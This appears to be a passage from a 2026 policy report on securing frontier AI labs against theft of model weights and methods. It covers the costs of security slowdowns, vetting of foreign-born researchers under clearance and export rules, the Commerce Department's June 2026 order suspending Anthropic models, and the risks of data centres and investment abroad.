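Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts most of the complaints about cost in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He argues that security burdens a company mainly by slowing it down, and that the direct costs matter less. If a measure cut a lab's speed by half, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, no company could adopt it alone and stay competitive. He thinks most individual measures would cause far less disruption than that, but that adopting all of them at once would cause a great deal.

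He would protect less, because he thinks that guarding most algorithmic secrets, which spread easily in conversation, would be too burdensome. Like RAND, he considers weights easier to guard, and he would put them in something like a deep vault. Employees would send approved kinds of requests through monitored channels and get answers back, up to a daily limit. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights. The lab could also adjust the balance between security and convenience for each model, so that only its most dangerous models would be difficult to work with.

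Brundage's best comparison is with the private keys that underpin secure websites. The organizations that hold the most important keys routinely keep them safe, even though billions of people depend on them and a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars. The comparison is limited because a key is tiny and can stay inside a single tamper-resistant device, whereas a frontier model has to run on thousands of chips. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, the chip features that would protect weights while a model runs, did not yet work for production-size models. It was still unfinished in July 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts ranked it fourth in importance among priorities for AI security and a secure hardware module for weights eighth.

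The weight enclaves in the draft standard follow the same principle as Brundage's vault. But Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research code and methods, so they put the researchers' whole network behind walls with no outside connection. This isolation causes much of the daily inconvenience. A lab that followed Brundage could leave most of its staff in ordinary offices with internet access.

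It would also leave the methods that produced the model fairly easy to steal. Brundage replies that methods are valuable only to someone with enough chips to use them, and that governments can control chips more easily. His plan therefore depends on export controls. If China buys, smuggles or makes enough advanced chips, a stolen training method could be more valuable to it than any one set of weights. Still, he makes a good case that labs should secure weights first, because a lab can protect them much better without making every researcher work like an intelligence officer.

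### When does a slowdown pay for itself?

Aschenbrenner's comparison asked how much of a lab's progress rivals would steal. A simpler calculation starts from the lab's lead. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and a theft of its weights would erase that lead. Security slows its work by a fraction s for a year, which costs 12s months of progress. If security also lowers the chance of theft during that year by Δ, it saves 4Δ months on average. It pays for itself if

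4Δ > 12s,

or Δ > 3s. A 20 percent slowdown loses 2.4 months, so security has to cut the chance of theft by more than 60 percentage points. A 5 percent slowdown loses only 0.6 months, and the figure falls to 15 points.

| Slowdown for one year (invented figures) | Progress lost | Cut in theft risk needed with a 4-month lead | Cut needed with an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 15 points | 7.5 points |
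| 10% | 1.2 months | 30 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 60 points | 30 points |
| 33% | 4 months | 100 points | 50 points |

If the lab had a 40 percent chance of losing its weights, eliminating that risk would not by itself justify a 20 percent slowdown. A 5 percent slowdown would be worthwhile if the added security brought the risk below 25 percent. The case for SL5 therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured.

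Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026, is the closest thing to a real figure for how much security work slows a lab. If all of the company's work had stopped for six weeks, it would have lost about 1.4 months of progress and needed to cut the risk of theft by 35 percentage points to make up for it. But the company delayed only the training of its latest model, partly to work on alignment, so the security work probably set it back much less. Anthropic also did not claim that the delay would take it to SL5.

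The example may overstate how much theft would shrink the lead, because stolen weights don't give the thief the methods behind the next model. If theft erased only half of the four-month lead, the cuts in theft risk needed to break even would double, and even perfect security wouldn't justify a 20 percent slowdown.

It also leaves out several things that favor security:

- Misuse. A thief might use the model for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. Someone who thought this harm as bad as losing another eight months of lead would need only a 20-point cut to accept a 20 percent slowdown.
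- Sabotage. An attacker who corrupted a training run could cost the lab months without stealing anything. Some of the same defenses would help prevent that.
- Rivals under the same rule. A common rule would keep American labs from losing ground to each other, though not to Chinese labs, so the example describes the cost to the country better than the cost to any one lab.

### If slower is better

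The calculation counts every month of delayed progress as a loss, but by 2026 some lab leaders doubted that it was. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for industry coordination on the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, said they agreed. Employees of AI companies had already published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

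Suppose the extra time to test models and prepare for them offsets half the harm from each month's delay. A 30-point cut in the risk of theft, rather than a 60-point cut, would then justify a 20 percent slowdown. If the extra time offsets all of the harm, the slowdown is no reason to reject SL5, and security is worthwhile even if it barely reduces the risk.

But security is a clumsy way to control the pace of AI development, because it slows all work that touches protected systems, including safety research, and a lab that adopts it alone doesn't slow its rivals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the employees' letter by proposing a more selective approach. The government would define in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky. A lab that crossed this threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power from its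 riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and want to avoid policies that put more cautious labs at a disadvantage.

Security also makes a deliberate slowdown safer. If a lab pauses with its newest weights poorly protected, a rival can steal them and use the pause to catch up or overtake it. So people who want a slowdown have more reason than most to want the weights secured first.

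### Who should pay?

Labs should pay for at least as much protection as their own potential losses justify, which is probably SL3. The case for public money is stronger above that level, and Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. They drew on the views of more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society. They disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from some of their recommendations.

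The experts' rankings suggest governments could start cheaply. The most cost-effective priorities were a shared library of security guidance, specifications for top-tier tests of labs' defenses, and plans for responding to incidents. Confidential computing and secure hardware for model weights were rated highly important, but they take much longer.

Labs could pass the cost on to customers through higher prices if they all had to meet the same standard. At its revenue pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have to raise prices by about 28 percent to cover $9 billion a year, assuming that nobody bought less. Some customers would switch to Chinese or freely downloadable models, which would partly defeat the purpose. Banks and government agencies with sensitive data might pay extra for a well-protected model, but students using a chatbot for homework probably wouldn't.

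The state could pay in several ways. Nevo proposes that it build and own the facilities. Brundage would rather it lower costs for everyone through research funding, tax credits for chipmakers, and published designs that any lab could copy. Fist and colleagues would let CAISI support labs' security work through contracts and give it at least $84 million a year. That would help with research but not construction, since even $10 billion is more than a century of that budget. Thiergart suggested cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for labs that reach a given security level. These cost the Treasury less but shift the burden to others, such as other electricity users or the data center's neighbors.

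A general subsidy to a company as rich as Anthropic would be hard to defend, because it would partly pay for security the company would have bought anyway. Public money would do more good spent on things every lab can use or only the government can provide, such as chip research, pilot sites, realistic test attacks and counterintelligence. The labs can afford their own buildings, guards and reviewers. If an agency wants stronger protection for a model it uses, it can pay for that in the contract, as the government often does with defense contractors.

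Public money can't compensate a lab for falling behind, however. A lab that works at 80 percent speed for a year loses 2.4 months of progress whether or not the government reimburses its security costs. A rule that also bound its American competitors would do more than a subsidy to keep the lab from falling behind them.

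## Can labs with many foreign-born researchers adopt defense-style vetting?

A lab that adopted defense-style security could also lose some of its researchers. The US government normally gives security clearances only to American citizens, and many of the people who build frontier models in the United States grew up elsewhere. The size of the loss would depend partly on how many of them have since become citizens, and labs don't publish that number.

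### Foreign-born researchers and foreign nationals

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that Khawam and Schnabel cite in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, reports that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the US.

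*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the countries of origin of a sample of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at US institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the US, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India.

None of these figures measures citizenship. A researcher who studied in Shanghai and later became a U.S. citizen counts as foreign in all of them, and so does an American who went to college in Toronto.

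There is even less information about individual labs. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, seven of them from China. These were star hires and may not resemble the rest of the staff. *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* (Hindustan Times) reports that the government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure may include people who have since left or become permanent residents, and it excludes people on other visas.

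The difference between foreign-born and foreign matters because two sets of rules draw the line in different places:

| Status | Security clearance | Controlled technology under export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, by birth or naturalization | Eligible | No license needed |
| Permanent resident (green-card holder) | Not eligible | No license needed |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Not eligible | No license needed |
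| Worker or student on a temporary visa | Not eligible | May need a license, depending on the technology and the person's country |

In rare cases the government gives a noncitizen limited access to particular classified information. Naturalized citizens are eligible for security clearances on the same terms as other citizens, but investigators consider close relatives abroad. A researcher with parents in Beijing may therefore wait longer or be refused.

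Green-card holders complicate defense-style vetting because clearance rules and export rules treat them differently. Ding, the Google engineer, and Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, were both permanent residents. Clearance rules would have kept them away from classified work, but the export rules on foreign employees would not have restricted them.

### How a conversation becomes an export

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague on a temporary visa, or explains controlled technology to him aloud, the law treats it as an export to the colleague's country. This is a deemed export. A lab has to work through several questions before it shares the information:

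1. Is the technology or source code controlled? The Commerce Department keeps a list, and information that is already public is generally exempt.
2. Is the employee a foreign person under the rules? Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not.
3. Which country does the export go to? Commerce looks at the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A researcher born in Iran who is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
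4. Would sending the technology to that country require a license? Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.
5. If so, will Commerce grant one? The lab applies for each person separately and submits a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work in the meantime.

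The State Department runs a stricter system for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Its policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

It is unclear how much of a frontier lab's work these rules cover. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Commerce has a control category for model weights but does not currently enforce it. Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology even if the model is not. Labs test unreleased models by asking them for help with chemical, biological or cyber weapons. If a model gives a good enough answer, the lab may have exported controlled technology to whoever ran the test.

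Companies in other industries manage such risks with a technology control plan, a document that sets out which employees may access which controlled information and how the company will enforce those limits. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A chip designer might put controlled drawings on a server that certain engineers can't open, then check the access logs.

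A lab would need to change this template, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would contain a lot about how researchers think and what they are working on, so the lab would have to guard them as closely as its other secrets.

### The order that locked out Anthropic's own staff

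On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules, without warning, to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the US and covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

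The government issued the order because Amazon had told officials about a way around the safeguards in Fable 5, not because employees had been spying. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Its foreign staff lost access because the government was dealing with a safeguard problem under a law that sorts people by nationality.

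Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets Commerce inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one as broad as the directive.

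On June 26 Commerce allowed selected companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. In the letter quoted by Reddie, it also told Anthropic that sharing the model with "Anthropic's foreign national employees" no longer required a license. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Foreign staff had been without Mythos 5 for two weeks and without Fable 5 for about eighteen days.

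It isn't clear which employees the order covered. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes green-card holders, but Khawam and Schnabel describe the order as covering foreign persons, a term that excludes green-card holders under the export rules.

The controls could return for another model. The Information, as cited by Khawam and Schnabel, reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar export restrictions could recur, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also listed "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" as a risk, though Hindustan Times notes that the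 filing doesn't show the government has taken any such actions.

A lab with a technology control plan would at least have a list of who can access each model and a way to revoke access for some of those people. It could then offer the government a narrower restriction than a complete shutdown.

### Khawam and Schnabel's graded vetting

Khawam and Schnabel would scale vetting to the damage an employee could do. Most staff would have their immigration status checked and their names searched on government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also be asked about their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, meaning regular travel there, business or financial ties, or continuing contact with government agents. The few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation,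 with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

They borrow the idea of substantive contacts from an ITAR provision that does not rule people out for their nationality alone. For the most sensitive jobs, they would adapt the government's clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence, loyalty to another country and money problems. Under such a system, an American engineer with large debts and a secret consulting contract in Shenzhen should worry a lab more than a Chinese engineer with no such ties.

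State law makes some of this vetting difficult. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy could learn from the report what investigators had noticed.

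Khawam and Schnabel suggest two remedies. NSPM-11 lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of assistance to labs, and under it the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

Under both remedies, honest applicants could lose a job over a mistake they never get to see. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in the US collapsed under scrutiny. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the government had racially profiled them. Contractor employees who are denied a clearance can usually see a statement of reasons and contest it. Anyone the government recommends against should have a similar right, even if some of the evidence stays secret.

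A larger weakness of Khawam and Schnabel's proposal is that it grades people by their access to models, weights and controlled outputs, because it is mainly a plan for complying with export law. Many of a lab's algorithmic secrets don't fit those categories. A researcher who never touches raw weights may still know how the lab trained its best model, and the proposal's lightest checks would do little to detect whether she was leaking it.

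### The calls for stricter rules

Kremer's group, Humans First, thinks labs employ foreign nationals with far too little federal oversight. Casiano (2026) reported the group's concerns for Fox News in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*. Kremer said the technology sector has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries, but she did not propose a specific vetting rule in the remarks Mint reported.

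She also wants scrutiny of contacts between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Nvidia says these were ordinary dealings with a customer. A rule on foreign employees would not cover these contacts, because the issue is whom an American company does business with.

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. On a podcast, he said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both labs, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He has not published evidence for this, and nobody has publicly identified a Chinese intelligence agent at either company.

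His figure isn't absurd, though. If n people each have a small chance q of working for Chinese intelligence, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the two labs employ 5,000 people between them. If each employee had only a 1 in 2,200 chance of working for China, the chance of at least one spy would be about 90 percent. At the same rate, the chance of a spy among the 20 people who could copy the weights would be less than 1 percent. The real risk is higher because a competent intelligence service would target those people, but someone can believe Coxon and still doubt that China could take a model whenever it liked.

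Coxon wants mandatory background checks, security like that of a nationalized project, and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace. Mandatory checks are compatible with Khawam and Schnabel's proposal. Aerospace-style limits would still allow labs to hire green-card holders, because ITAR lets companies give them access to controlled technology. Such limits would have admitted Ding and Alfozan. Excluding people in their position would require a rule based on citizenship, like the one for clearances.

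### Three ways to staff a secure lab

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 700 of them foreign-born. Of those 700, 250 have become citizens, 150 have green cards and 300 are on temporary visas. The lab therefore has 550 citizens and 450 noncitizens. It lets 100 researchers work directly with model weights, and at first this group has the same mix as the whole lab.

Suppose that one citizen in 1,000 and one noncitizen in 200 secretly works for a foreign state. No public data support these rates, which are chosen to favor exclusion by making noncitizens five times as likely as citizens to be spies. Suppose also that vetting catches half of the spies it covers, and that the lab loses one in twenty of the honest people it covers because they fail or refuse vetting.

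| Design (invented figures) | Researchers lost or moved | Chance of a spy with access to weights | Chance of a spy anywhere in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens-only lab, everyone vetted | 450 excluded, about 28 lost to vetting | 5% | 24% |
| Citizens-only core, only the core vetted | 45 moved out of the core, about 5 lost to vetting | 5% | 94% |
| Individual vetting of everyone | About 50 lost to vetting | 13% | 75% |

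The citizens-only lab loses nearly half its researchers and still has about a one-in-four chance of employing a spy. If it required security clearances, it would also lose some naturalized citizens with family abroad. If it instead used the export-control definition of a U.S. person, it could keep the 150 green-card holders.

A lab probably couldn't adopt a citizens-only policy on its own. Federal law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum, even though export rules allowed the company to hire them. The department later dropped the case. The government would have to require a citizens-only policy, and it would then share the blame if the lab fell behind.

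A citizens-only core protects the weights just as well and keeps nearly everyone employed, but 45 people lose the access they need for their current work. Some of them would each be the only person who understands a particular part of the training code. A citizens-only core also does little to protect algorithmic secrets, because the other 900 researchers, whom nobody has vetted, still know the methods.

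Of the three designs, only vetting everyone individually reduces the risk to secrets without dismissing people for their nationality. It leaves more risk around the weights, but only under the assumption that noncitizens are likelier to spy. If both groups spied at a rate of one in 1,000, the vetted mixed core would also have a 5 percent risk. Vetting may work less well for people who have lived mostly abroad, including recent citizens, because an American investigator can't easily check records in China or interview an old neighbor there.

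A foreign service that can't use noncitizens will also put more effort into recruiting citizens, which none of these percentages account for. Kevin Mallory, an American and former CIA officer, was in debt when he sold secrets to Chinese intelligence in 2017. He would have met a citizenship requirement, but a check of his finances might have raised concerns.

Kraus prefers vetting and better cybersecurity to immigration limits. He accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but argues that China is already so close behind that this limits how much it can gain by copying American methods. That is the weakest part of his case, because it would also be a reason not to spend much on security. His better point is that talented people will exist whatever the US decides, and the US is usually better off if they work in the country.

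The best choice is probably to vet everyone individually, to vet people who know the main training methods more thoroughly than Khawam and Schnabel propose, and to require citizenship for the very few who can copy weights. If only 20 people had that access, a citizens-only rule would move about nine of them out of those roles and cut the risk in the example from about 3 percent to 1 percent. Extending the rule to everyone who runs experiments on a model would affect hundreds of people and be much harder to justify.

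### Where excluded researchers would go

Most foreign-born researchers would probably try to stay in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to other countries. An older CSET study found that 91 percent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the US were still in the country five years after graduating.

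Those researchers stayed while they were free to do leading work in American companies and universities. Banning them from the labs would remove one of their main reasons to stay, so 10 percent is a poor guide to how many would leave. Some could move to universities or to companies the rule doesn't cover. A sudden ban would give people on H-1B visas little choice, because they generally have only up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

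A ban meant to keep American methods from China could drive the people who know those methods best to move there, and even a few departures can matter a lot. Of the ten who went to China, two founded startups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at some of the country's top universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the strongest that anyone can download.

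The effect on researchers who haven't yet come to the United States is harder to measure and may be larger. Researchers of Chinese origin rose from 29 percent of the authors sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, and the share at American ones fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang read this as a sign that more Chinese researchers are staying home, partly because Chinese labs now do frontier work. Simon (2026) argues in a Quincy Institute brief that abandoning educational exchange with China could weaken the American talent base more than it hurts China.

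A French or Indian engineer whom an American lab turned away could work in London without directly helping a rival state, and Britain has set up a £54 million fund to recruit leading researchers. China is recruiting foreigners too, with a new visa for young scientists and engineers and talent programs that also target people with no ties to the country.

The labs have an interest in keeping immigration open. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that talent was one of its most important advantages and that tighter immigration policies could make recruiting harder. The evidence on where researchers work supports this concern, but it doesn't show that every researcher needs access to everything.

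If the government restricts access by citizenship, labs should move the affected people to other work well before the rule takes effect. A dismissed researcher still remembers the lab's methods, and the lab can no longer see whom she talks to. The lab could instead keep her on with less access and offer her a reasonable path to regaining full access once she becomes a citizen. That gives her a reason to stay and keep the lab's secrets.

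## What would happen to operations abroad?

Some of a lab's foreign staff work outside the United States, and its buildings, investors and customers are also spread across many countries. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices. Most of Anthropic's data centers are in the US, but the company is expanding its network abroad to limit the damage from local opposition or power failures at home, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company also planned to offer shares to the public in Britain, Japan, Canada and several other countries. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi's large state-owned oil company ADNOC became an OpenAI customer and will use OpenAI's models to plan production,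 according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The rules for defense contractors are designed around American companies working in the United States. How poorly they fit a lab's foreign operations depends on whether the lab has people, model weights or money abroad.

### Working on the weights from London

Google bought DeepMind, a British company, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI researchers in 2023. Staff in London and California work on Gemini together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) still counts Britain as a country without a frontier lab, because DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, and its most capable products are American.

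A researcher in London can work on a model whose weights are stored elsewhere, because her code can run on chips there. If the US government treated those weights like classified information, she would probably lose this access. Her office couldn't get an American facility clearance, because only companies on American territory qualify, and she couldn't get a personal clearance unless she was an American citizen. Contractor employees who need classified material abroad must keep it at a site the US government controls, such as an embassy or a military base.

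Britain could grant the office a security clearance instead. It vets its own defense contractors, and the two governments have long agreed to protect each other's secrets. But officials have to approve what is sent between the two countries, which works better for drawings of a submarine part than for a model that engineers change every day.

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) protect American companies from foreign owners, so they would not solve this problem for DeepMind, a foreign company with an American owner. The government could still borrow their methods to separate Google's American frontier work from London. Under a special security agreement, for example, cleared American directors from outside the business join the board, and a board committee oversees security. The company also monitors electronic communication with its foreign affiliate and keeps records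 of visits, many of which need advance approval.

Google has a separate subsidiary, Google Public Sector, that serves government customers in the US. That separation is easier because the subsidiary mostly sells and adapts products that others have developed. Separating a research team would be much more disruptive. In a ten-person team split evenly between London and California, 25 of the 45 pairs of colleagues include one person at each site. If Google moved three of the London jobs to California, 16 pairs would still be split between the sites. Every code review or quick question between colleagues at different sites could need a record or an approval.

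Google would probably stop running such teams and give its London office projects that didn't need the protected weights. British researchers would then have less reason to stay, and Google would lose people it can't easily replace in California.

### Putting the weights in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt data center near Abu Dhabi and the first phase of a campus that could grow to five gigawatts. The local AI company G42 is paying for it, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* notes that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

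The Abu Dhabi site is mainly meant to run models quickly for users in the region, judging by Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*. Running a model requires its weights, even though it sounds less sensitive than training one. Researchers in London could work without a local copy of the weights, but the Abu Dhabi site would need one, stored in a building owned by a company that a foreign security official controls.

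Such a site could not get clearance under the contractor rules. The nearest equivalent would be an enclave under US government control, with American guards and cleared American technicians. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*, OpenAI has described the project as "developed in close coordination with the U.S. government", but coordinating on the deal does not give the government control of the building. Cisco will supply security technology for the network, which should help more against hackers than against someone with physical access to the servers.

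If chips could keep the weights secret from the building's owner, the location would matter much less. Until such chips work at full scale, OpenAI has to rely on guards, locks and the good faith of its host. It could also limit the damage from a theft by running only older or smaller models abroad.

### Drones over the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian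 drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Amazon divides its cloud region in the UAE into three zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The attack knocked out two of the three. Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an enemy can hit several zones at the same time.

The US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. An enemy therefore has a military reason to attack a commercial data center that runs AI models, even if most of its users are civilians.

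An Iranian military video singled out Stargate UAE as a target in April, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI sites across the region could come under attack if the war resumed. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reports that the first 200 megawatts are nearly finished and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company saying work on the site never stopped. He has an interest in saying so, and The National considered the progress unclear.

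Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the five-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defenses, and duplicate power and cooling. The redesign would make the campus harder to destroy, but it would also make model weights harder to protect from theft, because each site that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights and its own guards. Spreading the chips across sites can also slow large training runs.

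A drone strike can make model weights easier to steal, because guards leave, doors fail, and repair crews who have never been inside arrive in a hurry. A lab with weights in a war zone should keep the decryption keys elsewhere and be able to cut the site off within seconds.

Data centers in the US are much farther from Iranian drones, but saboteurs could still reach them. Distance from a hostile border doesn't guarantee safety either. Ukrainian drone strikes disrupted the Russian online retailer Wildberries, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

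### Foreign money

A company that seeks a facility clearance must disclose any foreign owner of 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. The remedy then depends mostly on how much power the owner has:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Likely effect on a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but can't choose a director | The board formally excludes the investor from protected information | Small |
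| Can choose a director but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement, with a cleared outside director | The investor's director misses some discussions |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement, or cleared Americans vote the investor's shares | The owner loses much of its say over protected work |

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reported owning about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, so OpenAI would have to disclose that stake. But the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, which suggests that the mildest remedy could be enough. Foreign shareholders would be even less of a problem for Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which an independent trust elects most of the board, the founders hold a majority of the votes on other matters, and business partners mostly own nonvoting shares.

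Gulf investment in OpenAI is harder to assess. Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a role in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Thirty billion dollars would buy at least 5 percent of OpenAI only if the company were worth $600 billion or less. But Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that first invested in OpenAI in 2024. Through different companies, he is linked to a shareholder, the owner of a data center and, since G42 joined the ADNOC deal, a business partner. None of these ties gives him control of OpenAI, but combined they could make the company reluctant to refuse him, so a government reviewer should consider them together.

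Contractors must also disclose when foreign customers together bring in 30 percent or more of their revenue, or when a single foreign customer brings in 5 percent or more. A successful lab could pass the 30 percent mark just by selling a popular chatbot around the world. Disclosure doesn't rule out a clearance, but a reviewer would learn little about the risk of espionage from such sales.

### When the host country has its own rules

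A lab operating abroad has to obey the host country's laws as well as American ones. American arms-export rules can require a company to keep people of certain nationalities away from protected work, while many other countries forbid employers to discriminate by nationality. The Australian branches of Boeing and Raytheon had to ask local tribunals for exemptions from discrimination law to follow the American rules. A lab that had to bar some of its London researchers from its model weights could face the same problem under British law.

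Inspection is another source of conflict. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check whether the developer complies. If an American rule allowed only cleared citizens to see the code, a lab couldn't satisfy both governments. This would be true even if the lab kept all its servers in the United States, because the European law applies to any company that offers its model in the EU.

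A Gulf government that defends a data center with its own missiles gains a reason to demand access. It will want to know what is inside, and its soldiers may need to enter after an attack. A treaty could limit this access. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state data on servers in Luxembourg that have embassy-like protection under a 2017 agreement. But a government hosting a frontier model would have a stronger motive to break such an agreement, because its intelligence service would gain a lot from copying the model, whereas Luxembourg has little reason to read Estonia's land registry.

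Anthropic warned investors that Washington might restrict the company's dealings with Chinese entities and that Beijing might retaliate by limiting access to American models, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A multinational bank with offices in the United States and China could then be unable to use one model for all its staff.

### What allied countries stand to lose

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue in their August 2026 paper that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defense and that Washington has shown it can switch them off. They rely heavily on the June export-control order against Anthropic, which at first made no exceptions for allies and cut off their businesses and government users without warning or compensation. France's president said Europeans couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

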